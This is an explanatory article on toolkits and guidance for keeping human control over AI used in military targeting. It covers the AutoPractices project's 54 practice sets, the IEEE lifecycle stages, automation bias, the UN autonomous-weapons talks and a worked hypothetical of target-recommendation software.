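# Best-practice toolkits for human control in military AI targeting: contents and effect on operators

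## AI in military targeting and the meaning of human control

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose whom or what to attack, carry out the attack and check its effects. Engineers developed the first air defence systems with autonomous functions in the 1960s, because planners doubted that a crew could react in time to a missile flying low over the sea. Software has since spread to earlier and less visible parts of the process, where artificial intelligence (AI) helps analysts sort intelligence and propose targets. Some weapons can also pick a target and strike it on their own.

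Governments that discuss military AI broadly accept that people, not machines, should decide on the use of force, a principle known as human control. They agree far less on what it requires of an individual analyst at work. Several research groups and professional bodies have therefore written toolkits, which are practical documents made up of recommended practices, questions, checklists or templates meant to help people apply the principle in their own work. One of the fullest is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which came out of a research project at the University of Southern Denmark.

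### From collecting information to assessing the strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published versions into four phases. Commanders first set the overall goals. Staff then identify and list targets and choose a suitable means of attack. Next, forces find the target and attack it. Afterwards, staff assess whether the attack worked. In practice the phases overlap and repeat, and staff can return to the target list if the damage was less than they wanted.

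Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire from a town. It collects drone video, informants' reports and the location data of thousands of mobile phones. It uses a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions to the person who decides. The system compares the phones' movements with those of known rocket crews and flags a warehouse and a man who visits it most evenings. An analyst reviews the flag, a commander approves the warehouse as a target and a planner picks the munition, perhaps with more software to estimate the damage to nearby houses. On the day of the strike, the system may track the man. Afterwards, it may compare images from before and after the strike.

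AI software can be used at almost any stage of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun find current or near-future uses in target identification, mission execution and assessment. They regard its use for setting the overall goals as more of an aspiration for now.

An autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, is used only during mission execution. In the same example, the army might launch a munition that circles above the fields outside the town and dives at any vehicle whose sensor signature matches a rocket launcher. A person still decides the type of target, the area and the length of time, but the weapon selects the specific target. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

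If the munition mistakes a baker's van for a launcher, it attacks the van unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by the decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the recommendation and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that protection against bad recommendations has to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard them. That protection therefore depends heavily on the operator, meaning the person who uses the system during an operation, including the analyst who reviews its output.

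The same weapon can serve as a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and a person decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. A crew can switch modes without changing the weapon, so a safeguard that depends on the label "decision support" may no longer apply after the switch.

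### What the law expects a person to judge

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these attacks whatever technology is involved, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

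A reading on a screen cannot settle any of the three. A commander cannot learn from a high match score for the warehouse whether a family lives upstairs, let alone whether their deaths would be excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, stresses that the law requires qualitative judgements that depend on context. The law therefore presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to make them.

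Time is the contested item on that list. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, and an army under fire can do less checking than one planning a strike for next week. Human Rights Watch argues that commanders who choose an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for not verifying. This argument clearly applies to planned strikes on fixed targets, but it is harder to apply to air defence, where the speed of the incoming missile limits the time available.

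### Why approving a strike may not amount to controlling it

Policy documents often use the phrase "human in the loop" to mean that a person must authorise each attack, but that person can still have very little influence on what happens.

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) examines this problem in air defence, loitering munitions (expendable drones that hover until they find something to attack) and decision-support software. Bode, a political scientist who also leads the AutoPractices project, identifies three difficulties in air defence. First, automation has turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who may have nothing useful to do for long stretches and then have to act very quickly with a poor grasp of the situation. Second, the systems are so complicated that operators may misread their behaviour. Third, operators often have only a couple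 of seconds to authorise or refuse an attack. Bode says these difficulties contributed to several shootdowns of civilian airliners and to friendly-fire incidents. The evidence consists of case studies from open sources, so it can show how operators lose control but not how often.

A decision-support system may give its user much more time to decide, but software that ranks targets has already influenced which ones an analyst sees. A commander who approves a strike on a warehouse has not considered the buildings that the system passed over, and may not know which phone records it relied on or how it weighed them. Human Rights Watch describes several sources of this opacity. The model may produce no reasoning that a person can read, and users may have no information about the input data. Sensors, classifiers and screens may interact in ways that nobody can trace. Secrecy rules or a supplier's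 commercial secrets may block access, or the unit may lack documentation or training. Extra time helps little if the operator has no independent information to check the recommendation against.

Automation bias makes matters worse. It means following an automated recommendation without enough checking, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who accepts the warehouse as a target despite drone video of children at its door makes the first error. An analyst who never looks for a school next door because no warning appeared on the map makes the second, which is much harder to detect afterwards because the record contains no bad recommendation. An operator who checks a correct recommendation and then accepts it has done the job properly, so agreement with the machine is not in itself a sign of automation bias.

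Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, put much of the blame for weak oversight of military AI on institutions. They argue that oversight satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement in name, while incentives, political resistance to accountability, geopolitical pressure, automation bias and opacity undermine it. If they are right, telling operators to be more careful will not achieve much by itself, because other people set the tempo and the incentives.

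### Control, judgement and agency

Official texts use several expressions for the human role, and each leaves part of that role undefined. "Human control", often "meaningful human control", is the oldest in the international debate. It suggests a connection between a person and what the weapon does. Bode notes that states have accepted a general commitment to human control without settling what quality of control is sufficient, and argues that the way they habitually design and use weapons has quietly been setting that standard. For example, if armies routinely field systems that give an operator two seconds to object, two seconds comes to seem acceptable.

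The United States prefers the term "human judgment". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 and quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A commander can exercise this judgment before any strike, for example by studying an area, finding it empty of civilians and releasing an autonomous weapon there for twenty minutes, even though nobody controls the individual strikes. The wording also lets the armed forces decide what level is appropriate. Other documents use the term "human oversight", which is looser still, since a person can oversee a process without being able to stop it.

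The AutoPractices Project uses "human agency" and defines it as a capacity with three parts. A person must be able to:

1. "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in a relevant context";
2. deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time;
3. act in a way that can affect the use of the system.

The parts are joined by "and", so all three must be present. An air defence operator may understand the system and have a working abort button, yet lack agency because they must decide before they have time to deliberate. The analyst with the warehouse may have all afternoon and full power to refuse, but no way to foresee when the software will go wrong. A liaison officer may see the error clearly but have no authority to halt the strike. The word "control" alone would not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies: more time for the air defence crew, better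 information for the analyst, and a change in authority for the officer.

The definition also has limits. It describes a capacity, which people may not always use. The project intends it for everyone involved with a system, from officials to engineers, but some of the specialists who helped write the toolkit said it seemed to be about the moment of use. The project also assumes that people exercise their agency lawfully and with humane intentions. A commander who understands the system, takes time to think and knowingly approves an unlawful attack still has full agency, and better interfaces and training do not protect against that.

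### Nine stages, most of them before the attack

The main source on people other than the operator is IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper published in October 2024 by a research group at the IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of a large engineers' organisation. It aims to identify the technical considerations that bear on legal requirements, ethical debate and human responsibility across the whole life of a military system. The group divides that life into nine stages. The table lists the stages under the group's names, with decisions added here as illustrations for software that recommends targets.

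| Lifecycle stage | A decision that can shape a later strike |
|---|---|
| 1. Before system development | Which uses to rule out from the start |
| 2. Research and development | What data to train on and what the screen will show |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Whether a supplier's product suits the intended use |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Which conditions to test and how much error to tolerate |
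| 5. Considering the human: education, training and human-system integration | How operators learn to check a recommendation |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Whether to use the system in this conflict at all |
| 7. Operational-level command and control | Where, and against what, units may use it |
| 8. Tactical employment | Whether to attack this target now |
| 9. Review, reuse and/or retire | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system |

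Some of the framework's stages have to follow one another, but many overlap or begin at about the same time. The framework also includes activities, such as risk assessment, that continue throughout the lifecycle. A single assessment at the start would not be enough, because an error rate that a ministry accepted for spotting tanks in open desert needs to be reviewed when a brigade wants to use the same software in a city.

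The moment that "human in the loop" brings to mind comes only at the eighth stage, after other people have made many of the choices that matter. Blanchard and Bruun point out that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can require targeting decisions, including decisions about generalised target types, as early as design and development. An engineer who decides that the screen will show a confidence score but not the evidence behind it limits what the analyst can question. Early decisions matter even more with an autonomous weapon, because the limits on target type, area and duration may be the last control anyone exercises before the explosion.

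This is why the guidance covers decisions made before development. That does not mean careful design can replace an attentive operator. Human Rights Watch warns that simulations and operational trials give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, so some faults will first appear in use. Commanders can also use a system in conditions its designers did not anticipate. In a statement to the June 2026 UN discussions, Bode (2026) argued that the stage of use cannot be separated from the earlier ones, and called for documentation throughout the lifecycle and feedback loops between the stages. Engineers have to tell analysts what they know about the training data and hear back about any faults the analysts find.

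### Why the field relies on voluntary guidance

Humanitarian law is binding, but it has no specific rules on training data, interfaces or confidence scores. According to SIPRI's *Map of Practices* (2025), an earlier product of the AutoPractices project, no legally binding international rules specific to military AI existed as of September 2025. Diplomacy since then has not produced any.

The main negotiating forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference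 then met in Geneva in November to decide the next step.

The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules on a short timetable, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, so majority support was not enough. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that "develop" replaced it.

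Opinions of the result differ. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it a "significant achievement" and reports her view that a binding instrument was still possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month in which 163 states had called for the negotiation of an instrument. Some observers now want to move the talks to a forum that does not require consensus.

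Even a strong treaty from this process would not apply to much of the targeting cycle, because the mandate concerns autonomous weapons and the software that flagged the warehouse is not an autonomous weapon. States discuss such software in other settings, including the June 2026 exchanges at the UN and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The summits have produced outcome documents, and the United States has sponsored a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Human Rights Watch finds such texts too abstract and fears that the language of "responsibility" may blur duties that states already have under international law. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until firmer safeguards exist.

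Toolkits are a more modest response to the same gap. An armed force that accepts the principle of human control can change its training or purchasing rules without waiting for 128 states to agree. The AutoPractices Project presents its work as a complement to international principles and keeps its recommended practices separate from legal obligations. The drawback is that a ministry can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking any rule.

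### How a toolkit could lead to fewer wrongful attacks

For a toolkit to prevent attacks that are unlawful or that hit the wrong people by mistake, four things must happen in sequence.

1. People read it. They also have to be the right people, such as procurement officials, software designers, trainers and commanders. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, describes a first phase of dissemination in which the specialists who helped to create the AutoPractices toolkit raise awareness of how everyday practices shape the emerging norm of human agency.

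2. Organisations put it into their procedures. A recommendation to test the interface becomes a clause in a contract, or a recommendation to train operators becomes a course with hours and instructors attached. An official can admire a toolkit and never get this far, for want of money, authority or time.

3. Operators act differently. They look at the original video, ask for a second source, or override the system, meaning that they reject or reverse its recommendation or action. More overrides are not automatically an improvement, since an operator who has merely become suspicious may throw out correct recommendations along with wrong ones. The change has to make operators better at telling the two apart.

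4. Fewer wrongful attacks follow. Much besides the operator's skill affects this outcome, including the rules of engagement, the quality of the intelligence and the amount of civilian harm that commanders are prepared to accept. So does the number of strikes. If better checking halves the share of attacks that go wrong while faster software triples the number of attacks, the total of wrongful attacks rises by half.

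## The AutoPractices toolkit: how it was made and what it asks for

The Center for War Studies (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark published the AutoPractices toolkit on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after the AutoPractices Project ended. The toolkit contains 54 sets of recommended practices for officials, engineers and military personnel, covering both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Armed forces already follow many of these practices with other equipment, such as testing it, training people on it and recording what went wrong. The project wants them to do the same with AI, and to pay renewed attention to some existing practices because AI raises particular problems for human agency.

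### How everyday practice can set a norm

Political scientists define a norm as a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour. States usually establish new norms in public, through UN debates and negotiated texts. Bode's research starts from the observation that norms can also form without debate, from how people design, test and operate weapons. Ruigrok's article for the European Research Council, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), gives the example of landmines, which armies used for decades before diplomats negotiated a convention on them.

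Air defence is Bode's main case. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) objects that weapons with autonomous functions are already in service and have influenced what states understand by human control, though diplomats tend to discuss autonomous weapons as a future problem. For example, an air force might buy a missile system that gives its operator ten seconds to approve a target, which Bode told Ruigrok is sometimes all the time an operator has. Instructors would teach crews to decide in ten seconds, and engineers would copy the figure into the specification for the next system. Years later, a diplomat who has to say how much human control is enough might hesitate to propose a definition that the country's own air defences would fail, even though nobody had decided that ten seconds was long enough to verify a target. Bode applies similar reasoning to drones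 in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*.

The AutoPractices project tries to reverse this process. According to CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies*, the official description of the project's aims, people who work with these systems could establish a better norm by changing what they do, without waiting for a treaty. If ministries wrote a minimum checking time into their contracts and instructors taught it, a longer check could come to seem as normal as the ten-second one.

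The downward drift has more evidence behind it than the upward movement. Bode's team studied the drift through manufacturers' brochures, informal conversations and accident reports, while the upward movement is so far a hypothesis. Speed and workload pushed air defence crews into a passive role without anyone recommending it, whereas longer checks take time and staff. The project team expects change to be gradual and to depend on whether existing policies allow it. Bode does not regard better practice as a replacement for law. She told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding rules, but that "even then, we will need bottom-up practices to make it real".

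### Forty-nine experts, a survey and two workshops

The team began with a literature review, which produced the three-part definition of human agency, and adopted the IEEE group's nine stages as its lifecycle. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it sent selected experts an online survey of eight optional, open-ended questions. The first asked for a sentence or two on what ensuring human agency means. Most of the others asked for up to three items each, such as main concerns, helpful activities, harmful activities and training needs. The last asked how to assess risks and which existing frameworks were useful. The team also interviewed experts, adapting its questions to each person's field.

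Forty-nine people took part through the survey, an interview or a workshop. The team chose them for their knowledge of military AI or of AI in general. They included lawyers, engineers, ethicists, civil society representatives, and current and former military personnel, from every continent except Antarctica. The team did not publish the number of people in each group, because participants might classify themselves differently than the team would. Readers therefore cannot tell how many were serving officers, or whether any participant had reviewed machine-generated targets at work.

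To analyse the answers, the team used NVivo, a program for labelling and grouping passages of text. It started with nine themes that the literature had led it to expect, revised them while reading and ended with eight. These appear in SIPRI's *Map of Practices*, the interim document whose launch on 4 September 2025 SIPRI announced:

- AI should not replace human decision-making, especially on the use of force.
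- People must be able to intervene throughout the lifecycle.
- Users and developers should exchange feedback, including after deployment.
- Training should reach everyone involved and continue over time.
- People must keep asking whether a system is politically, legally and ethically suitable.
- Testing should be extensive and continuous.
- Identifiable people must remain accountable.
- Organisations should follow detailed frameworks for assessing risk.

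The answers were analysed for common patterns. The map does not show how many experts supported each practice, so one person's suggestion may appear beside one that nearly everyone made. "Best practice" here means a practice that informed people recommended. Asking for recommendations cannot establish which ideas work best, but it is a sensible way to collect ideas from several professions, since a software engineer may never have thought about rules of engagement, or a lawyer about screen layout.

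Twenty-one experts joined the two workshops, one online on 26 May 2025 and one in Odense on 17 June. The original plan was for three workshops, according to CORDIS. Participants discussed a draft of the map and then worked through a fictional scenario. The team wrote the toolkit in the second half of the year, sent a draft to the 21 participants and revised it in response to their comments. The other 28 contributors had taken part only through the survey or interviews.

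### The underwater-drone scenario

Bode and Ariel Conn, who teaches computing ethics, had prepared the scenario for the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. In it, a navy wants new software for a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. The drones track and classify objects and help operators decide what to attack. At four stages of development, participants had to choose between designs that each had a drawback.

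One choice concerned the data link, which has limited capacity. If the drones select which data to send and what to display first, the operator gets a readable picture quickly but cannot see what was left out. If the drones send everything, the link slows down and the full picture may arrive late. In terms of the project's definition, the first design weakens the operator's understanding and the second weakens the operator's ability to decide in time.

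Another choice arose during testing. A drone detects an object it cannot identify and queries the operator, who recognises it as harmless. Under one design, the operator can immediately teach the swarm to treat that object as harmless in all situations, and the drones no longer send queries about it. Under the other, the operator can only log the object, and any change to the swarm's software must go through a new round of testing.

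The first design gives the operator more influence at that moment. It also changes the swarm's error rate during the mission, and if the operator has mistaken a mine for a barrel, no later operator will receive the query. The second design keeps the error rates at their tested level, but the drones may keep sending queries about the same barrel all night.

The AutoPractices Project provides neither correct answers nor a count of the participants' choices. One of its final recommendations does address the second problem, by calling for extra safeguards, such as closer monitoring and reviews before and after use, for systems that continue to learn after deployment.

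### Where the 54 sets of practices fall

The project labels each set of practices by which of the three parts of human agency it supports. A set can have more than one label, and 18 of the 54 sets have all three. The table counts the labels in the toolkit's overview.

| Stage | Sets of practices | Understand and foresee | Deliberate and decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
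| Research and development | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Procurement and acquisition | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| TEVV | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Education, training and human-system integration | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Political and strategic considerations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Operational command and tactical employment | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Across all stages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 42 | 41 | 27 |

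More than half of the sets, 29, belong to the first four stages, and only six concern the period when a unit is using the system. This follows the experts' answers, most of which dealt with early stages. The team takes this as a sign of how much the early stages matter, but it may also reflect who answered. Policy specialists and engineers probably know more about procurement rules and design than about work in a targeting cell, and without figures for each group, nobody can check whether this affected the results.

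The capacity to act receives the least attention. Half of the sets support it, but the seven in the training stage cover only understanding and judgement. The gap is partly a matter of labelling. One of the seven includes training operators to use intervention mechanisms and backup measures, which clearly prepares them to act, yet its only label is understanding. A separate recommendation on training across the whole lifecycle has all three labels, but it is in another chapter. The team arranged the toolkit so that readers could concentrate on the stages they work in, and an instructor who read only the training stage would miss that recommendation.

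These counts show which subjects recur, not how important each one is, since one working off switch may matter more than several awareness courses. The interface, meaning the screen and controls people use to work with a system, appears in the titles of seven sets. Before development, officials weigh the need for information against the danger of overloading the user. Designers then work with users on the screen, avoid features that nudge people towards one option and show which data points led to a target. Testers later check whether people can understand the result.

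The advice on interfaces is not entirely consistent. The AutoPractices Project recommends adaptive interfaces that adjust to fatigue and mental load, but in its advice on training it notes that an interface is more predictable when it does not constantly change. Both points are reasonable, since a tired analyst may need a simpler screen but may also miss a warning that has moved. The project leaves designers to find the balance.

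### How an early risk threshold shapes later checks

For research, procurement, testing and use, the toolkit recommends in nearly the same words that people implement the risk framework and the forms of intervention that officials chose earlier. This recommendation connects more of the lifecycle than any other practice in the toolkit.

Before development, officials establish the system's role in the use of force, such as analysing data, recognising patterns or recommending a course of action. They then decide how much risk they will accept and set the boundaries between risk levels. They assign a form of human intervention to each level, with higher risk requiring more intervention. Developers build these interventions into the software, procurement officials check that a purchased product has them, and testers try them under realistic conditions and in unusual cases. Commanders and operators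 apply the interventions during operations. Afterwards, reviewers compare what happened with the original risk framework and decide whether to keep, change, pause or withdraw the system.

Cross-checking a recommendation against other intelligence gives the analyst something to deliberate about, and a slower tempo allows time for it. One of the experts surveyed called this slower tempo "tactical patience", and the team kept the phrase. Review by several operators can catch one person's mistake, unless they all rely on the same misleading screen. Manual override and deactivation let a person act on a doubt.

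A log of the targeting process cannot stop an attack under way, but developers and later users can learn from it, so the AutoPractices team labels logging as a support for understanding. The higher the risk, the more detailed the log should be. The team compares one version to an airliner's flight recorder, which collects evidence about malfunctions and accidents. Ideally, this version would also record the system's reasoning, but that requires AI whose reasoning people can interpret, and the team acknowledges that some systems, such as large language models, are hard to explain.

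It makes sense to reserve the heaviest checks for the cases where a mistake would do most harm, because analysts who had to spend an hour on every recommendation would soon stop doing it properly. But this arrangement depends heavily on the first judgement, and the team warns that later testing may be unable to repair a risk that officials ignored at the start. Exceptions are another difficulty. An expert quoted in SIPRI's *Map of Practices* wanted to limit the speed of decisions but permit a rapid process in situations that are "absolutely time critical", such as an incoming missile. A unit under pressure may think that many situations qualify.

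### One system through nine stages

The army in the earlier example, which wanted to stop rocket fire from a town, could have prepared its target-recommendation software using steps like those below. The steps follow the AutoPractices Project's practices, but the distances, times and events are imaginary.

Before development, defence officials, military lawyers and senior officers write down that the software is for planned attacks on rocket launchers and rocket stores in and around one town. They note that it will recommend targets, which is riskier than sorting video. For any recommendation within 200 metres of an inhabited building, they then require a second source that does not rely on phone data, approval by two analysts and at least twenty minutes of checking. The record is a signed description of the permitted use, with a table of risks that names the official who accepted each one.

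During research and development, the engineers notice that nearly all their phone data come from that one area, and they record this in a data sheet that later users have to read. Analysts help them design the screen. It shows which phone movements led to a recommendation, offers alternatives such as further surveillance, and blocks a high-risk recommendation until two analysts have each entered a reason for approving it. The engineers leave a log of their design choices.

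During procurement, officials compare the finished product with the permitted use and discover that the supplier has shortened the minimum check to five minutes because another customer preferred it. Analysts tell them that five minutes is too short to find and watch the relevant drone video. The officials insist on twenty minutes, and the acceptance report records the dispute and its outcome.

For TEVV, the ministry brings in testers who do not work for the supplier, along with analysts and lawyers. They try difficult cases, including a baker whose delivery round resembles a rocket crew's movements. The software recommends attacking the bakery, and several analysts approve the attack because the screen shows the van's route but not how long it stops at each address. The testers send the screen back for redesign. Their report lists the kinds of places where the software performs worst.

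At the training stage, instructors include the bakery case in their course. Analysts practise on recommendations that are right, wrong or ambiguous, learn about automation bias and rehearse what to do if the enemy jams the phone network. Training files record which version of the software each person has learned, so the unit knows who needs a refresher after an update.

Some months into the war, the government considers using the software in a port city 300 kilometres away, which is a political and strategic question. Ministers and senior commanders ask how well it would work there, and nobody knows. They also ask how the enemy might respond, for instance by giving the phones of rocket crews to civilians. They refuse permission until the testers have repeated their work with local data, and they record this condition in a written decision.

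At the operational command level, the commander confines the software to the original town and limits each pair of analysts to twelve high-risk recommendations per shift, because twelve checks of twenty minutes already take four hours. The limit goes into the written orders.

The tactical stage begins when the software flags the warehouse. A house stands 60 metres away, so the high-risk rules apply. The first analyst opens the phone data and finds it persuasive. The second opens the drone video, sees children at the warehouse door and rejects the recommendation. The log records the recommendation, the software version, what each analyst looked at and for how long, and why they disagreed.

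At the review stage, a panel of officers, lawyers and engineers compares six months of logs with the risk table. Most of the rejected recommendations concern buildings where a family lives above a business. The panel suspends the software's use for such buildings, sends the cases to the developers and requires a new test before lifting the suspension. The developers use the panel's report as they start work on the next version.

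If the officials had left distance out of the risk table, the warehouse would have appeared as a routine recommendation needing only one approval, which the first analyst would have given. The testers would have had no two-person rule to test, and the instructors would have had no reason to teach one. All nine sets of records could still have been complete. Even with a good threshold, the outcome depended on the second analyst being willing to contradict a colleague, which no document can guarantee.

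### Presentation to states in June 2026

On 16 June, Bode (2026) presented two of the toolkit's recommendations at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Both address what she calls nominal human control, in which people are in the loop but in no position to judge. She noted that the draft text under negotiation in the expert group on autonomous weapons already contained measures that seemed designed to prevent this.

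The first recommendation was to connect the people who use a system with those who worked on it earlier, and to give users ways to cross-check and challenge its output. In the warehouse example, this covers the second analyst's access to the drone video and the review panel's message to the developers. The second was to keep consistent documentation, so that knowledge and concerns are passed through the chain of command.

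Both suited an audience of diplomats, because states can adopt them without first agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons or on how long a check should last. For the same reason, neither solves the central difficulty of air defence, which is that an operator with ten seconds has no time to consult other sources, however good the channels and records are. Bode also told the meeting that the effect of feedback ultimately depends on whether the organisation's culture is open to it.

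### What the toolkit leaves to its users

The toolkit sets no minimum checking time or acceptable error rate. It also doesn't rank its 54 sets of practices, so a ministry that can adopt only a few has to decide for itself which to choose. The closest thing to an order of priority is four summary messages: set boundaries early, maintain feedback, invest in training, and adopt a plan for carrying out the practices.

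The AutoPractices Project left these details open on purpose. Armed forces differ in money, staff, technical expertise and dependence on private companies, and an army at war cannot organise training the way a peacetime army does. The experts came from different professions and did not always agree, and the team chose to present a range of possible solutions instead of settling their differences. One expert described the aim as a framework that many people could translate into practice. The team is also wary of checklists, because staff may tick off legal and ethical requirements just to get a product delivered. It recommends precise metrics for testing instead, but does not supply any.

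These are good reasons for leaving out universal numbers, since the twenty minutes that suit a planned attack on a warehouse would be far too long against an incoming missile. They are weaker reasons for leaving out minimum requirements, because a rule that a named official must sign each risk threshold would suit almost any army. Some of the experts' proposals were also more specific than the final text. SIPRI's *Map of Practices* includes a four-level risk scale, from "untenable" down to low, and contract clauses that would let users demand changes at no extra cost if a system's behaviour drifted in a way that reduced human control. The toolkit has neither, although both would leave plenty of room for local choices.

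The assumption of good faith matters most when officials set the thresholds, because the organisation that wants the software also decides what counts as high risk. Officials who want more strikes could define high risk so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies, and everyone afterwards could still follow the recommended practices fully. The team recommends independent audits during testing, but those would help only if the auditors could question the threshold.

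The toolkit does not cover capacity building, meaning the money, people and skills needed to carry out the practices. The team suggests three first steps: take stock of available resources, compare current practice with the toolkit and choose priorities, and exchange experience with others. Countries that buy finished systems will have particular trouble with the seven sets on research and development, because a foreign supplier may have completed that work before the buyer sees the product. The team concedes that involving users so early may be difficult for these countries. It also expects that some of the practices will need adapting for AI agents, which can act without direct human guidance.

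The project reports no test of whether any of the 54 sets changes what people do. The phase it called implementation, from July to December 2025, consisted of writing the toolkit. CORDIS describes changed practice as something for the long term. The labels in the overview table, like the practices themselves, come from the experts' descriptions and the team's reading of them. When the team marks interface testing as supporting all three parts of agency, it is stating how such testing ought to help. To find out whether the twenty-minute rule helps, researchers would have to impose it on some analysts and not others, mix known errors into the recommendations and count how many each group caught.

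## Other guidance documents: checklists, question banks, templates and mandatory rules

Ministries are free to ignore the advice in the AutoPractices toolkit. Other documents with the same aim range from lists of questions to orders that military staff must obey. Australia has a *Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, the Alan Turing Institute in London offers a system card template, and the Asser Institute in The Hague has proposed using rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. How much such a document can help an operator depends largely on what it requires someone to produce and what happens if they don't produce it.

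### Questions that can become contract terms

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They work at CNA, an American research organisation, and the US Office of Naval Research sponsored the study. They phrased each risk as a question and sorted the questions into 13 groups, or dimensions:

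1. Standard semantics and concepts: people at every stage use the same terms.
2. Continuity of legal accountability: a person is legally accountable for the system at all times.
3. Degree of autonomy: people can adjust how much the system does alone as conditions change.
4. Necessity of autonomy: the military advantage justifies the added risk.
5. Command and control: people keep control of the system, and it can detect and prevent unintended consequences.
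6. Presence of protected persons and objects: the system can identify them and does not intentionally harm them unlawfully.
7. Pre-operational audit logs: records show where the data, software and hardware came from.
8. Operational audit logs: records show the system's inputs, actions and outcomes.
9. Human-machine teaming: people exercise judgement, particularly over the use of force.
10. Test and evaluation adequacy: tests represent the expected environment as fully as practicable.
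11. Autonomy training and education: everyone involved understands the system well enough to do their part.
12. Mission duration and geographic extent: a long or far-ranging mission does not invalidate the earlier risk assessment.
13. Civil and natural rights: systems other than lethal autonomous weapons protect people's rights, and engineers look for bias.

A fairly small part of this concerns the operator's judgement. The questions on human-machine teaming fill about three of some forty pages, compared with seven for protected persons and objects. However, the questions on training and on command and control also affect what an operator can do.

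Procurement staff can rewrite each question as a "shall statement", the engineers' term for a requirement that a supplier has to meet. For example, the question of whether analysts can see why the software recommended a target might become "The system shall display the sensor data behind each recommendation within two seconds." A tester can check this by timing the display. A supplier can ignore a question in a research report without penalty, but if its system fails a contract test, it may have to redo the work before it is paid.

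Commanders, the other intended users, would go through the questions as a checklist before an operation. CNA (2021) describes this checklist, too, as "measurable and testable", which seems optimistic for some of the 13 dimensions. Testers can time a display, but two competent commanders could disagree about whether autonomy is necessary for a mission, because the answer depends on how they weigh military advantage against risk.

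Stumborg and colleagues proposed that the Pentagon make features that enable ethical use a mandatory key performance parameter, one of the few requirements that a programme treats as essential. They also wanted an official list of the questions, public as far as possible, and risk checklists in military doctrine. These remain a research organisation's recommendations. The report has never had legal force, so later changes in American policy have not repealed it.

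### A template and a case study

Some guidance gives users a structure to fill in. In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) reduce the IEEE group's nine lifecycle stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They wrote the note as experts for a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. At every stage, a development team evaluates legal, regulatory and policy requirements, considers the training and needs of the people involved, and assesses risk.

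Four stages and three activities make a grid of twelve boxes. A risk assessment spans all of them, and the team drafts it during planning and updates it at each later stage. The team also has to decide who is responsible for each activity and keep logs and records of key decisions.

Assaad and Hepworth apply the grid to an imaginary command-and-control system that helps a commander find and track threats. In the planning stage, the team works out what training the commander, maintainers, safety staff and designers need. In the development stage, the commander takes part in the tests, because a system that works when tested alone may still fail when a person uses it. If the commander makes no decision about a possible action, the system takes no further step. This default is useful because an attack doesn't go ahead if a tired or distracted commander fails to respond, as it would in a system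 that proceeds unless someone objects.

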